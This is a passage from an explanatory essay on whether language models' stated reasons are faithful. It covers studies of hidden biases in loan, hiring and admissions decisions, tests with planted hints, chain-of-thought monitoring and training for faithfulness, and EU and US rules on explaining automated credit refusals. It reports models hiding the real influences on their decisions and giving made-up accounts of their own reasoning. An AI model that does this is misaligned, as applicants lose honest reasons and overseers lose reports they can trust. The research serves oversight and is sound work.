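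Earlier researchers mostly began with a list of biases they suspected. Arcuschin and colleagues wrote a program that makes its own list. It sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and shows three from each group to a language model. Without seeing any decisions, the model suggests factors that might affect them. For each factor, the program writes two versions of an application, one that emphasises the factor and one that removes it. Another model checks that the two versions don't differ in other ways, and 42% of the suggested factors failed this check.

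The program also drops any factor that the tested model openly cites. It tries the remaining factors on 200 applications and doubles the number at each stage. It stops testing a factor early if the evidence is already strong or if the factor has almost no chance of reaching significance. Stopping early saves about a third of the cost.

The team tested Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4, none of which is current. Each model decided whether to interview job applicants (1,336 résumés), approve loans (2,500 synthetic applications) and admit students to university (1,500 synthetic applications).

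In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation, the model approved one and refused the other. It called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one reply and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it in the other, and either reply would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

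All 22 gender bias results that Arcuschin and colleagues detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic bias results favoured minority applicants. Several of these results come from testing the same bias in different ways, for example by changing a first name or a pronoun. The hiring results for gender and race agree with those that Karvonen and Marks had found by hand in the same résumés. Three models also favoured loan applicants who seemed proficient in English, two favoured a formal tone, and QwQ-32B preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. The shifts ranged from 1.5 to 6 points.

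Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean that a factor systematically shifts decisions, and they leave it to others to judge whether the shift is unfair. Few people would defend counting an applicant's religion, but some might defend counting the care taken over a letter. The direction of a bias may partly reflect other features of the applications, such as women's names appearing more often with certain occupations.

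To check their method, the team instructed a model to apply certain biases, either secretly or openly. The program found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. Some individual results are less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the size of the shift includes zero for a third of the detected biases. The program can also miss any factor that no model suggests.

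A model with few unverbalized biases isn't necessarily fair. Grok had none in admissions, where its responses cited most facts about applicants' backgrounds. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan cases, it called such details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The program counts this as citing them, whether or not they affected the decision.

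### Hints planted in the question

Most research on faithfulness uses an easier test, in which researchers plant a hint and check whether the model reports using it. Chua and Evans gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If a model switched to D, a second model judged whether its chain of thought acknowledged that the hint had changed the answer, which required more than repeating the professor's opinion.

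They wanted to know whether reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, are more faithful than ordinary ones. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, admitted the professor's influence 59% of the time, but its ordinary counterpart did so only 7% of the time. The results depended heavily on the hint:

| Hint | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
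|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for the answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer falsely presented as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

When a user simply asked "Are you sure?", almost no model admitted that the question had made it change its answer.

Chen and colleagues ran another well-known version of this experiment in 2025, using six kinds of hint. Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports their finding that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so a long explanation isn't necessarily faithful.

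Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with openly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. When Young classified the same answers by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

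The models in the same experiment mentioned the hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of their final answers, according to a keyword count. A bank is more likely to send an applicant the final answer than pages of reasoning, so the applicant may get the text that discloses less.

### Why reasoning models admit hints more readily than biases

Reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones at admitting hints, but Arcuschin and colleagues saw no such advantage with natural biases. They compared QwQ-32B with an ordinary model from the same family on loan applications. Both had the same number of unverbalized biases, and the program removed about 97% of the candidate biases for each model because the model openly cited those factors.

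Differences between the tests probably account for this. A planted hint specifies an answer, which usually conflicts with the one the model reached by itself. A reasoning model that writes out its doubts is likely to write about the conflict. For example, one of Chua and Evans' models preferred another option but decided to "respect the professor's choice". An applicant's name or religion doesn't specify an answer and may only make the model judge the applicant's debts more leniently, in which case the model writes about the debts.

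Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested part of this explanation in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026). They asked 15 models about disputed matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, after giving them information about the user's views. Sometimes a summary stated the user's preference, and sometimes the model had to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history. All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to follow the preference when they had to infer it, and also when the information came from a software tool instead of the user's message. A loan application resembles the emails more than the summary, though the study didn't include decisions about applicants.

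The two tests also differ in that Chua and Evans count answers in which a model admits to using a hint, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues count factors that a model rarely cites. A model could therefore become more open in many of its answers and still have just as many unverbalized biases. A good score on planted hints is weak evidence that the bank's model would admit to using a postcode.

### Does the reasoning affect the answer?

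Tests with hints check for reasons that a model leaves out. Other experiments, mostly from 2026, test whether the reasoning a model does write affects its answer.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly and put a mistake into one step of its reasoning. They deleted everything after the mistake and made the model continue from there. With the small model Gemma-2-9B, the mistake led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. On easy problems, the model mostly reached the right answer despite the mistake. Jia and Mu had used different kinds of mistake for maths than for the other problems, but difficulty still had an effect when they used the same kind throughout. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

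Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's influence without adding mistakes to the reasoning. They had a model finish its answer 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The difference between the two rates is the step's importance. In one geometry problem, the model checked its own work in two steps that read almost alike. One had no effect, while the other exposed a sign error and raised the rate from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42.

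Important steps were rare, though more common on hard problems. Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify these steps from the text. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. If a trained judge can't reliably tell which steps mattered, a loan officer reading the bank's records probably can't either.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models by removing one sentence of their reasoning at a time. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, removing a sentence changed its answer only 0.1% of the time, compared with 88% for o4-mini, a model trained specifically to reason. On medical questions, removing any one sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time.

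Written reasoning can be useful even if removing one sentence rarely changes the answer. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of maths problems without written reasoning and 96% with it, yet removing a single sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. A model may also have written two independent lines of reasoning, each sufficient for its answer, so that removing a sentence from one leaves the other intact. Basu and Chakraborty reply that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 such lines to explain its result, but two would be enough.

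A correct answer does not show that the stated reasons are faithful either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between correctness and faithfulness across models and sets of questions, although models tended to be less certain of answers whose reasoning scored as less faithful.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

The dispute took shape in July 2025 with *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025). In the revised version, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a chain of thought doesn't count as an explanation unless somebody has verified it. They set four conditions:

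- **Causal relevance:** altering a stated reason should be able to change the conclusion.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion should come from the stated reasoning and not from something else, such as a hint.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning should include every critical cause, though not every calculation in the network.
- **Soundness:** it should meet the proper standards of logic or law. They hold models to this less strictly, since a model may really have reasoned badly.

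The loan model's explanation fails on completeness because it omits the postcode. It fails on relevance too, because the income made no difference.

Barez and colleagues collect examples of each kind of failure. In one, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers who examined the network found that it relied partly on shortcuts resembling a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying.

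A likely cause is that a transformer does many calculations in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of text. The text may describe one route to the answer when the network used several. Barez and colleagues think this will limit faithfulness even in larger models, but acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from small ones.

They also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine, at 40% (14 of 35 papers).

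Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that tests with hints do not distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. Any short account of a complicated process leaves things out. They applied other tests to chains of thought that did not mention a hint, and found that many of these chains still influenced the answer. In some cases the hint changed the answer by changing the reasoning, even though the model never mentioned the hint.

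They also sampled many answers to the same question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought from a small Gemma model mentioned it was close to 90%. Taking more samples barely raised that chance when the hint was a black square or a line of metadata. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But an applicant gets only one explanation, and if it omits the postcode, they can't object to its use.

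METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defends a more practical use of chains of thought. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), it gave models maths problems too hard for them, with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others were puzzles that the models could solve only by reasoning in writing. In 21,272 runs with the harder clues, METR found three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

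This is a less demanding standard than Chua and Evans used. A model passed if it wrote out the calculation that the clue called for, even if it never acknowledged the clue. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they weren't reliable even on complex clues. Still, a separate model that read the problem, the reasoning and the answer detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. A chain of thought can therefore help someone find out what a model is doing even when it doesn't fully explain why.

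Barez and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend that people keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, and agree that the text is more likely to be part of the real computation when a task is hard. The disagreement is mainly about what people need from the text. An engineer watching for a complicated plan may need only some trace of it, while a refused applicant needs to know the factors that counted against them, including simple ones.

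A loan decision is probably a less favourable task. A model can respond to a postcode without writing anything down, just as METR's models could use a stated answer. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that written reasoning helped mainly with maths and symbolic problems and did little for softer judgements such as common-sense questions. Those results are old, and an application with conflicting evidence may require more thought. In Basu and Chakraborty's experiments, three models whose reasoning usually had little effect relied on it more when a review contained conflicting signals. But *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model that needs its written reasoning may still leave out something relevant. It could work through an applicant's debts step by step and still judge the applicant more harshly because of the postcode.

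### Training models to give their real reasons

Asking for better explanations seems to achieve little. Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step of its reasoning was necessary. It wrote more steps, but the share that affected its answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

Training has larger effects, but they are not always good. Developers often train models to produce answers that a second model rates highly, using its ratings in place of human users' ratings. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as the second model and found that it rated answers that concealed a hint's influence above answers that admitted it. Rewarding only correct final answers avoids this problem, and Chua and Evans suggest that this may explain why reasoning models are more open about such influences. However, Basu and Chakraborty cite work by Han and colleagues (2026) in which rewarding only correct final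 answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

Hase and Potts (2026) reward faithfulness directly in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. A model answers a question that contains a hint, and a second model reads its reasoning and predicts how the first would have answered without the hint. If the prediction is correct, Hase and Potts reward the reasoning. If not, they have the first model rewrite its reasoning to state the hint's influence, then train it on the new version.

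They then measured how well a monitor could tell from the reasoning whether a hint had changed the answer. To calculate the score, they multiplied the share of influenced answers that the monitor caught by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly cleared, then took the square root. A monitor that caught a quarter of the influenced answers and never raised a false alarm would score 50 out of 100. Training raised the score for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with open weights, by about 35 points. In one comparison, the new method gained 27 points, while an earlier method, which trains models on reasoning rewritten to mention hints, gained 5.

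The improvement was much smaller without planted hints. When the second model had to predict answers to related questions, such as one asking for the least of something instead of the most, its accuracy rose by only 2 points. The training also didn't help with hints that argued against an answer. That could matter for loan decisions, where many facts count against approval.

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which researchers change the factors that a model called decisive and reward it if its decisions change as its reasoning implies. Basu and Chakraborty instead reward a model when removing a step in its reasoning changes its answer. They have tried this only on a very small model and 200 maths problems. A model could also earn the reward by making its reasoning more fragile instead of revealing more of its real reasons.

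Hase and Potts's training makes a model more likely to admit that it used a hint, but isn't meant to stop it from using hints. The model may still defer to the professor as much as before. If the same training worked on loan applications, the bank's model would still count applicants' postcodes against them, but it would tell them it had done so.

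## What explanations and records does the law require?

Even if a model's explanation correctly states that an applicant's postcode affected the decision, the bank could leave that out of its letter to the applicant. Whether it may do so depends on the law. The law may require the bank to give applicants reasons they can understand without technical training. It may also require the bank to provide records and documentation detailed enough for auditors and regulators to check the whole system.

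### A phone contract in Vienna

The leading European case on explaining automated decisions is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. It began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had rated her finances automatically and found them inadequate. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

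Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that this information didn't allow her to understand the score. The company provided nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

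CK challenged the city's decision in a Viennese court, which asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given each factor and the ranges within which different data counted the same. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The court had reason to want a check, because the score that the company had shown CK indicated very good credit, yet she had been refused a €10 contract because of the real assessment.

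The Viennese court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts. In February 2025 the Court held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated system works and of its decision about them. This had been in doubt, partly because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble. *The Right to Explanation of a Credit Score* describes the right as one of the most contentious topics in EU data protection law. The Court reasoned that people can't fully use their GDPR right to contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it.

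Under the ruling, Dun & Bradstreet must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language. It can't simply hand over an algorithm or describe every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. But a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that the Viennese court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how much a change in CK's data would have changed the result.

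The word "actually" is important for language models because a fluent self-explanation that leaves out the postcode doesn't describe the principles that the bank's model applied. CK had received two conflicting results, and the Court similarly said that if the real assessment differed from the one she had seen, the company had to explain the difference. However, the Court didn't adopt the Viennese court's suggestion that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself.

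A company also cannot refuse an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data. The Court ruled that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

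A bank that rents a language model therefore probably can't rely on a secrecy clause in its contract with the AI company. But it may have little to give a court, because it has never had the model's weights.

### Which decisions give a right to reasons

CK had a right to an explanation only if a decision "based solely on automated processing" had affected her significantly. But Dun & Bradstreet had only assessed her, and it was the phone company that had refused the contract. The Court had addressed this problem in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, about a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to refuse a loan. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender could say that a person had made the decision, the agency could say that it had only supplied a number, and the applicant could not get an explanation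 from either.

A bank therefore can't escape the GDPR's rules by having an officer sign whatever a language model recommends, because the rules depend on how heavily the officer relies on the recommendation. SCHUFA was about a numerical probability, so applying it to a written recommendation would extend the ruling, but the same reasoning seems to fit. If the officer weighs the evidence independently, the decision isn't solely automated and this right doesn't apply.

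For loans, a newer law covers many of those cases. The European Union's revised Consumer Credit Directive lets applicants ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of their creditworthiness assessment, including its logic and risks. This right applies if the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Mondaq's *Implementation Decree CCD II And Consultation On The Commission Rules*, an article on the Dutch version of the rules, adds that applicants can ask for a review and that the lender must tell them if it rejects their application.

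The directive has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers credit of up to €100,000 with no minimum, according to The Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). It would therefore cover the invented €10,000 loan. However, a directive generally binds private lenders only through national law. Ireland's regulations took effect on the same day, while the Dutch law was still going through its final stages in late October, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Status CCD II* (2026).

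The EU's AI Act extends a right to reasons beyond credit, to areas such as hiring and education. Under *Article 86*, a person can ask the organisation using an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if three conditions hold:

- The organisation based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. That list includes systems that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. (Article 86 excludes the systems for critical infrastructure on the same list.)
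- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already gives them the same right.

Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. A job applicant whom software ranked 200th could use it even if a recruiter made the final choice.

### Does Article 86 already apply?

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has no practical effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk, Article 6, is in a part of the AI Act that has been postponed. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act and entered into force six days before Article 86 began to apply, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Those sections contain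 the main rules on high-risk systems, and Article 6 is in Section 1. The amendment left Article 86 unchanged because that article is in Chapter IX.

The European Commission explained in slides from December 2025, circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so nobody has duties under Article 86 before then. The slides concern the Commission's proposal, but the final law postpones the same sections, so the reasoning still holds. Annex III already lists the systems, but Article 6 makes them high-risk, so a claimant's argument that the list is enough would look weak.

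Some people will have to wait beyond December 2027, because the amended Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before then unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the preamble to the new law (Council of the European Union, 2026), the exemption also covers new copies of an older system if the design stays the same. If a bank kept its old credit software and replaced only the language model inside it, somebody would have to decide whether that was a significant change in design.

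### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American credit law is more specific about what a refusal letter must contain. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just write that the applicant failed to reach its minimum score or meet its internal standards. The duty is the same whether a loan officer, a scoring model or a language model made the decision.

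The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. American applicants can therefore learn which factors mattered without learning what change would have led to an approval.

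In the loan example, a correct notice under American law would list the late payments and the place of residence as reasons. It would leave out income, which the model mentioned in its self-explanation but which had no effect on the decision. Naming the place of residence might invite a claim of racial discrimination, since districts often differ in their racial make-up. A bank that knows its model uses postcodes therefore has a duty to disclose this and a legal reason to stop it.

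The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its technology is too complicated to understand. In 2023 it added that lenders can't choose the nearest reason on a sample form if that reason isn't the real one. The circulars interpret an existing duty, so lenders would still have to give accurate reasons if the Bureau withdrew them.

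No general federal law requires reasons for automated decisions outside credit, but some states have tried to require explanations. California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 that let people ask about the logic of automated systems used for significant decisions, and compliance is required from January 2027. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that included a duty to give reasons for unfavourable decisions, but legislators postponed it in 2025.

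| Rule | What triggers it | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A solely automated decision with significant effects, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| Consumer Credit Directive | An assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing | An explanation of the assessment, and a review |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | A decision based on a high-risk system's output, with harmful effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
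| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit, however the lender reached it | The specific principal reasons |

### Records for auditors and regulators

An auditor checking how a bank treats a whole district needs records of many decisions and information about how developers built and tested the system. The AI Act requires these records and this information from providers, who develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name, and from deployers, who use them. A bank that builds its own credit tool on a rented language model would probably be both.

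High-risk systems must automatically log events that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also write technical documentation that covers the system's design, training data and test results. The amended European Union text requires this documentation to show that the system complies with the rules and to give authorities the information they need "in a clear and comprehensive form". Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form.

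The Act also requires human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties would be hard to meet if people could interpret a model's output only through the model's own explanation, which may be false.

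A bank that rents its model depends on the supplier for much of this information. The amended Act therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of the model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation through the authority that supervises the system. For some systems built by the same company as the underlying model, the EU's AI Office can order access and explanations itself, but not for certain systems provided by financial institutions.

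Like Article 6, these duties on high-risk systems begin in December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms. According to the law's preamble, the delay occurred because technical standards and guidance were late and governments were slow to set up authorities. Several governments had still not appointed their authorities when the Future of Privacy Forum published *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

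In April 2026, three US federal bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk, which is the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses a sound one. The new guidance covers testing, validation, monitoring and models bought from suppliers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published it with a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin confirms that the guidance does not cover generative AI, including language models, because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", and that it does not cover AI agents either.

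So the guidance covers a scoring model that a bank uses to judge a loan, but not a language model used for the same loan. The practical difference may be small, because the guidance isn't enforceable and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. The regulators also withdrew older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. In April they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. The exclusion of language models doesn't affect a lender's separate duty to give applicants specific reasons.

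### What a log can establish

Suppose the refused applicant complains, and an auditor opens the bank's log for that decision. The bank has kept a thorough one:

| Entry in the log | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The application as the model received it | The model had the postcode and a record of two late payments | Whether the postcode affected the decision |
| The model's version and instructions | The bank told the model to ignore postcodes | Whether the model did so |
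| The output: "refuse", with a probability of 0.80 and written reasons | The decision, and the reasons the model gave | Whether those were its real reasons |
| An officer's approval 40 seconds later | A person signed the refusal, and did so quickly | Whether the officer considered the case |

If the applicant had made only one late payment, the auditor could see from the log that the bank had used false data, which would settle the complaint at once. The log could also reveal a mismatch like the one in CK's case, where the company had shown her a better result than the one behind the refusal. But a log can't show what would have happened with a different postcode, because it records only what did happen and in what order.

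To find that out, the auditor has to run the model again. In the invented example, withholding the postcode lowers the probability of refusal from 0.80 to 0.50. If the model returns only its decision and chooses at random with those probabilities, one new run is weak evidence, because the unchanged application would also be approved one time in five. A hundred runs of each version would give about 80 refusals with the postcode and 50 without it.

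This works only if the log contains the full application and instructions and if the same version of the model is still available. If the supplier has retired that version, the auditor can test its successor, which may treat postcodes differently. The AI Act doesn't solve this problem. It sets the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. If an applicant complains after seven months, the bank may also have deleted the log, unless another law requires it to keep records for longer. American lenders, for example, must keep consumers' applications, and the information used to judge them, for 25 months.

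### Do explanation methods meet these duties?

A self-explanation is concise and in plain language, as the GDPR requires. But a bank that sends it to the applicant without checking it can't know whether it describes the principles actually applied. Under American law, too, a notice based on a self-explanation would be inaccurate if it left out one of the principal factors.

A counterfactual explanation that the bank has checked by running the model best fits the GDPR, and the Court has indicated that it may be enough. A bank can produce one even if it rents the model. But the bank chooses which changes to test, so it could truthfully tell the applicant that fewer late payments would have led to an approval without ever testing the postcode. The Court didn't specify which changes a company must test, and a free-text application can be changed in far too many ways to test them all.

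American lenders need a ranking of factors, which is closer to what feature attribution provides. In the loan example, the SHAP scores rank the late payments first and the postcode second, so the principal reasons are easy to pick out. The commentary on Regulation B allows several methods for choosing reasons from a scoring system. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed. A language model has no separate score for each factor, so a bank can't apply this method directly. The bank would first have to divide the application's text into facts and choose a replacement for each fact it removes, and both choices can change the ranking.

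These laws don't directly address decisions that depend partly on random choice. If the model had a one-in-five chance of approving the loan, chance was part of the procedure the bank applied, and a letter that mentions only late payments and a postcode leaves this out. The bank could avoid the problem by always taking the model's more likely answer.

None of these laws gives an applicant the right to a mechanistic account, and the Court's objection to describing every step suggests that such an account wouldn't satisfy the GDPR by itself. A regulator could still use it as evidence. But most of the documentation the AI Act requires is about design, data and tests, which a provider can describe without being able to explain any single output.

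The bank could meet its duties to applicants much more easily if the language model only filled in a form and the bank then applied a short published rule to that form to make the decision. The principal reasons would follow from the rule, and anyone could work out which change would have led to an approval. The log would need to contain both the original letter and the completed form, so that an auditor could check whether the model had misread the letter.

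## Does an explanation help a person overturn a wrong decision?

Suppose the bank correctly explains to the refused applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had made no late payments. If the refusal was right, the applicant can pay on time for a year and apply again. But an applicant who was refused by mistake wants to get the decision reversed, and advice on how to improve doesn't help them do that.

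Recourse lets a person get a better decision later by changing their circumstances, while contestability lets them challenge a decision as wrong and have it reversed. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse is cooperative, since an applicant who seeks it from a bank accepts the decision and trusts the bank's advice. Contesting a decision is adversarial, and a bank may prefer that nobody finds its mistakes.

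The two aims also require different facts. A jobseeker who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview can look for another internship. Learning that they would have got the interview if they were three years younger is useless as advice, but it may be strong grounds for a complaint.

### When an explanation clashes with common sense

Many researchers have hoped that explanations would serve both aims. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who popularized counterfactual explanations, expected such explanations to help people contest decisions (quoted in Huang and Grote). According to Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Selbst and Barocas described how this might work. A person compares the explanation with their own sense of how such decisions should be made, and a clash suggests that the model has made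 an error.

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a well-known set of 1,000 German loans and searched for the smallest change that would turn a refusal into an approval. The tree refused one applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Most people would expect two nearly identical applications to get the same answer, and would not expect a larger request to help.

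The tree was a poor model. It was right about 68% of the test loans, while approving everyone would have been right about 70%. But the clash doesn't show that this applicant should have got the loan, because the model's mistake may have been that it would lend 1,382.

Common sense can also be wrong. A lender has a good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, even if they are otherwise alike. A very high income can go with unstable self-employment, so it doesn't always make repayment more likely.

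### What makes a decision wrong

To say what an explanation can prove, Freiesleben and colleagues define three decisions about the same applicant:

- **The normatively correct decision** is to approve if the applicant will in fact repay. Nobody can know this in advance.
- **The epistemically correct decision** is to approve if p(x) > τ. Here x is the true information about the applicant, p(x) is the true probability that someone with that information repays, and τ is the threshold the bank has chosen.
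- **The actual decision** is to approve if the model's estimate of that probability exceeds τ. The estimate may be inaccurate, and the bank may have fed the model false information.

"Correct" here means correct by the bank's own standards. An applicant could argue that the threshold is too strict or that the bank's aims are unfair, but Freiesleben and colleagues set these objections aside. They reason that most disputes never reach a court, and that a bank will find it hard to reject an argument based on its own rules.

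### An error somewhere nearby

They then prove what three common methods can establish, assuming that the applicant's common sense is right. If two nearly identical applicants should get the same decision but the model treats them differently, one of the decisions must be wrong. A counterfactual explanation can reveal such a pair, but not which decision is wrong.

A slightly adapted version of their example shows why. Each applicant has a single score x between 0 and 1, the true probability of repayment equals x, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x for scores below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest. An applicant with a score of 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused. A score of 0.26 would give an estimate of 0.52, enough for approval. The applicant has found a real error, but it is the approval at 0.26, because under the bank's own rule an applicant with either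 score should be refused.

LIME, which imitates the model around one case, can prove even less. At a score of 0.60, the same model estimates a probability of 0.80, and its estimate falls as the score rises, although the true probability goes up. LIME would correctly show this backward relationship. Yet the model correctly approves the applicant, and its decisions about everyone with a similar score are also right. This relationship shows only that some of the estimates are inaccurate.

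The third method, Anchors, looks for conditions that are enough to settle the model's decision in nearby cases. In the German data, a simpler tree refused all 83 training applicants who had a certain checking-account status and wanted a loan for more than 31.5 months. Ten of them had good savings, and someone might believe that people with good savings should get loans of that length. If that is right, the model made mistakes, but refusing a particular applicant with no savings may not be one of them. An applicant with good savings has a better case, but the bank would first have to accept that belief.

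### One explanation for a right and a wrong refusal

Suppose the bank uses a model to estimate the probability of repayment, and approves applicants who score above 0.80. Our applicant, who earns 2,400 euros a month, gets an estimate of 0.76, so the bank refuses the loan. It truthfully explains that another 200 euros a month would have changed the result, because the estimate would then have been 0.81.

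| | If the refusal is wrong | If the refusal is right |
|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate at 2,400 euros | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Model's estimate at 2,600 euros | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Explanation | "200 euros more would have been enough" | "200 euros more would have been enough" |
| True probability at 2,400 euros | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Correct decision under the bank's rule | Approve | Refuse |

The explanation is the same because the bank calculates it from the model's estimates alone, without using the true probability. LIME and Anchors also examine only the model, so they can't distinguish the two situations either. Common sense doesn't help, since anyone would expect a higher income to count in an applicant's favour.

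Even in the right-hand column, 70 out of 100 applicants would repay. The bank's rule requires it to refuse all 100, and the refusal is normatively wrong for those 70. Our applicant may be one of them, but nothing on the application form can show it.

### Equally good models that disagree

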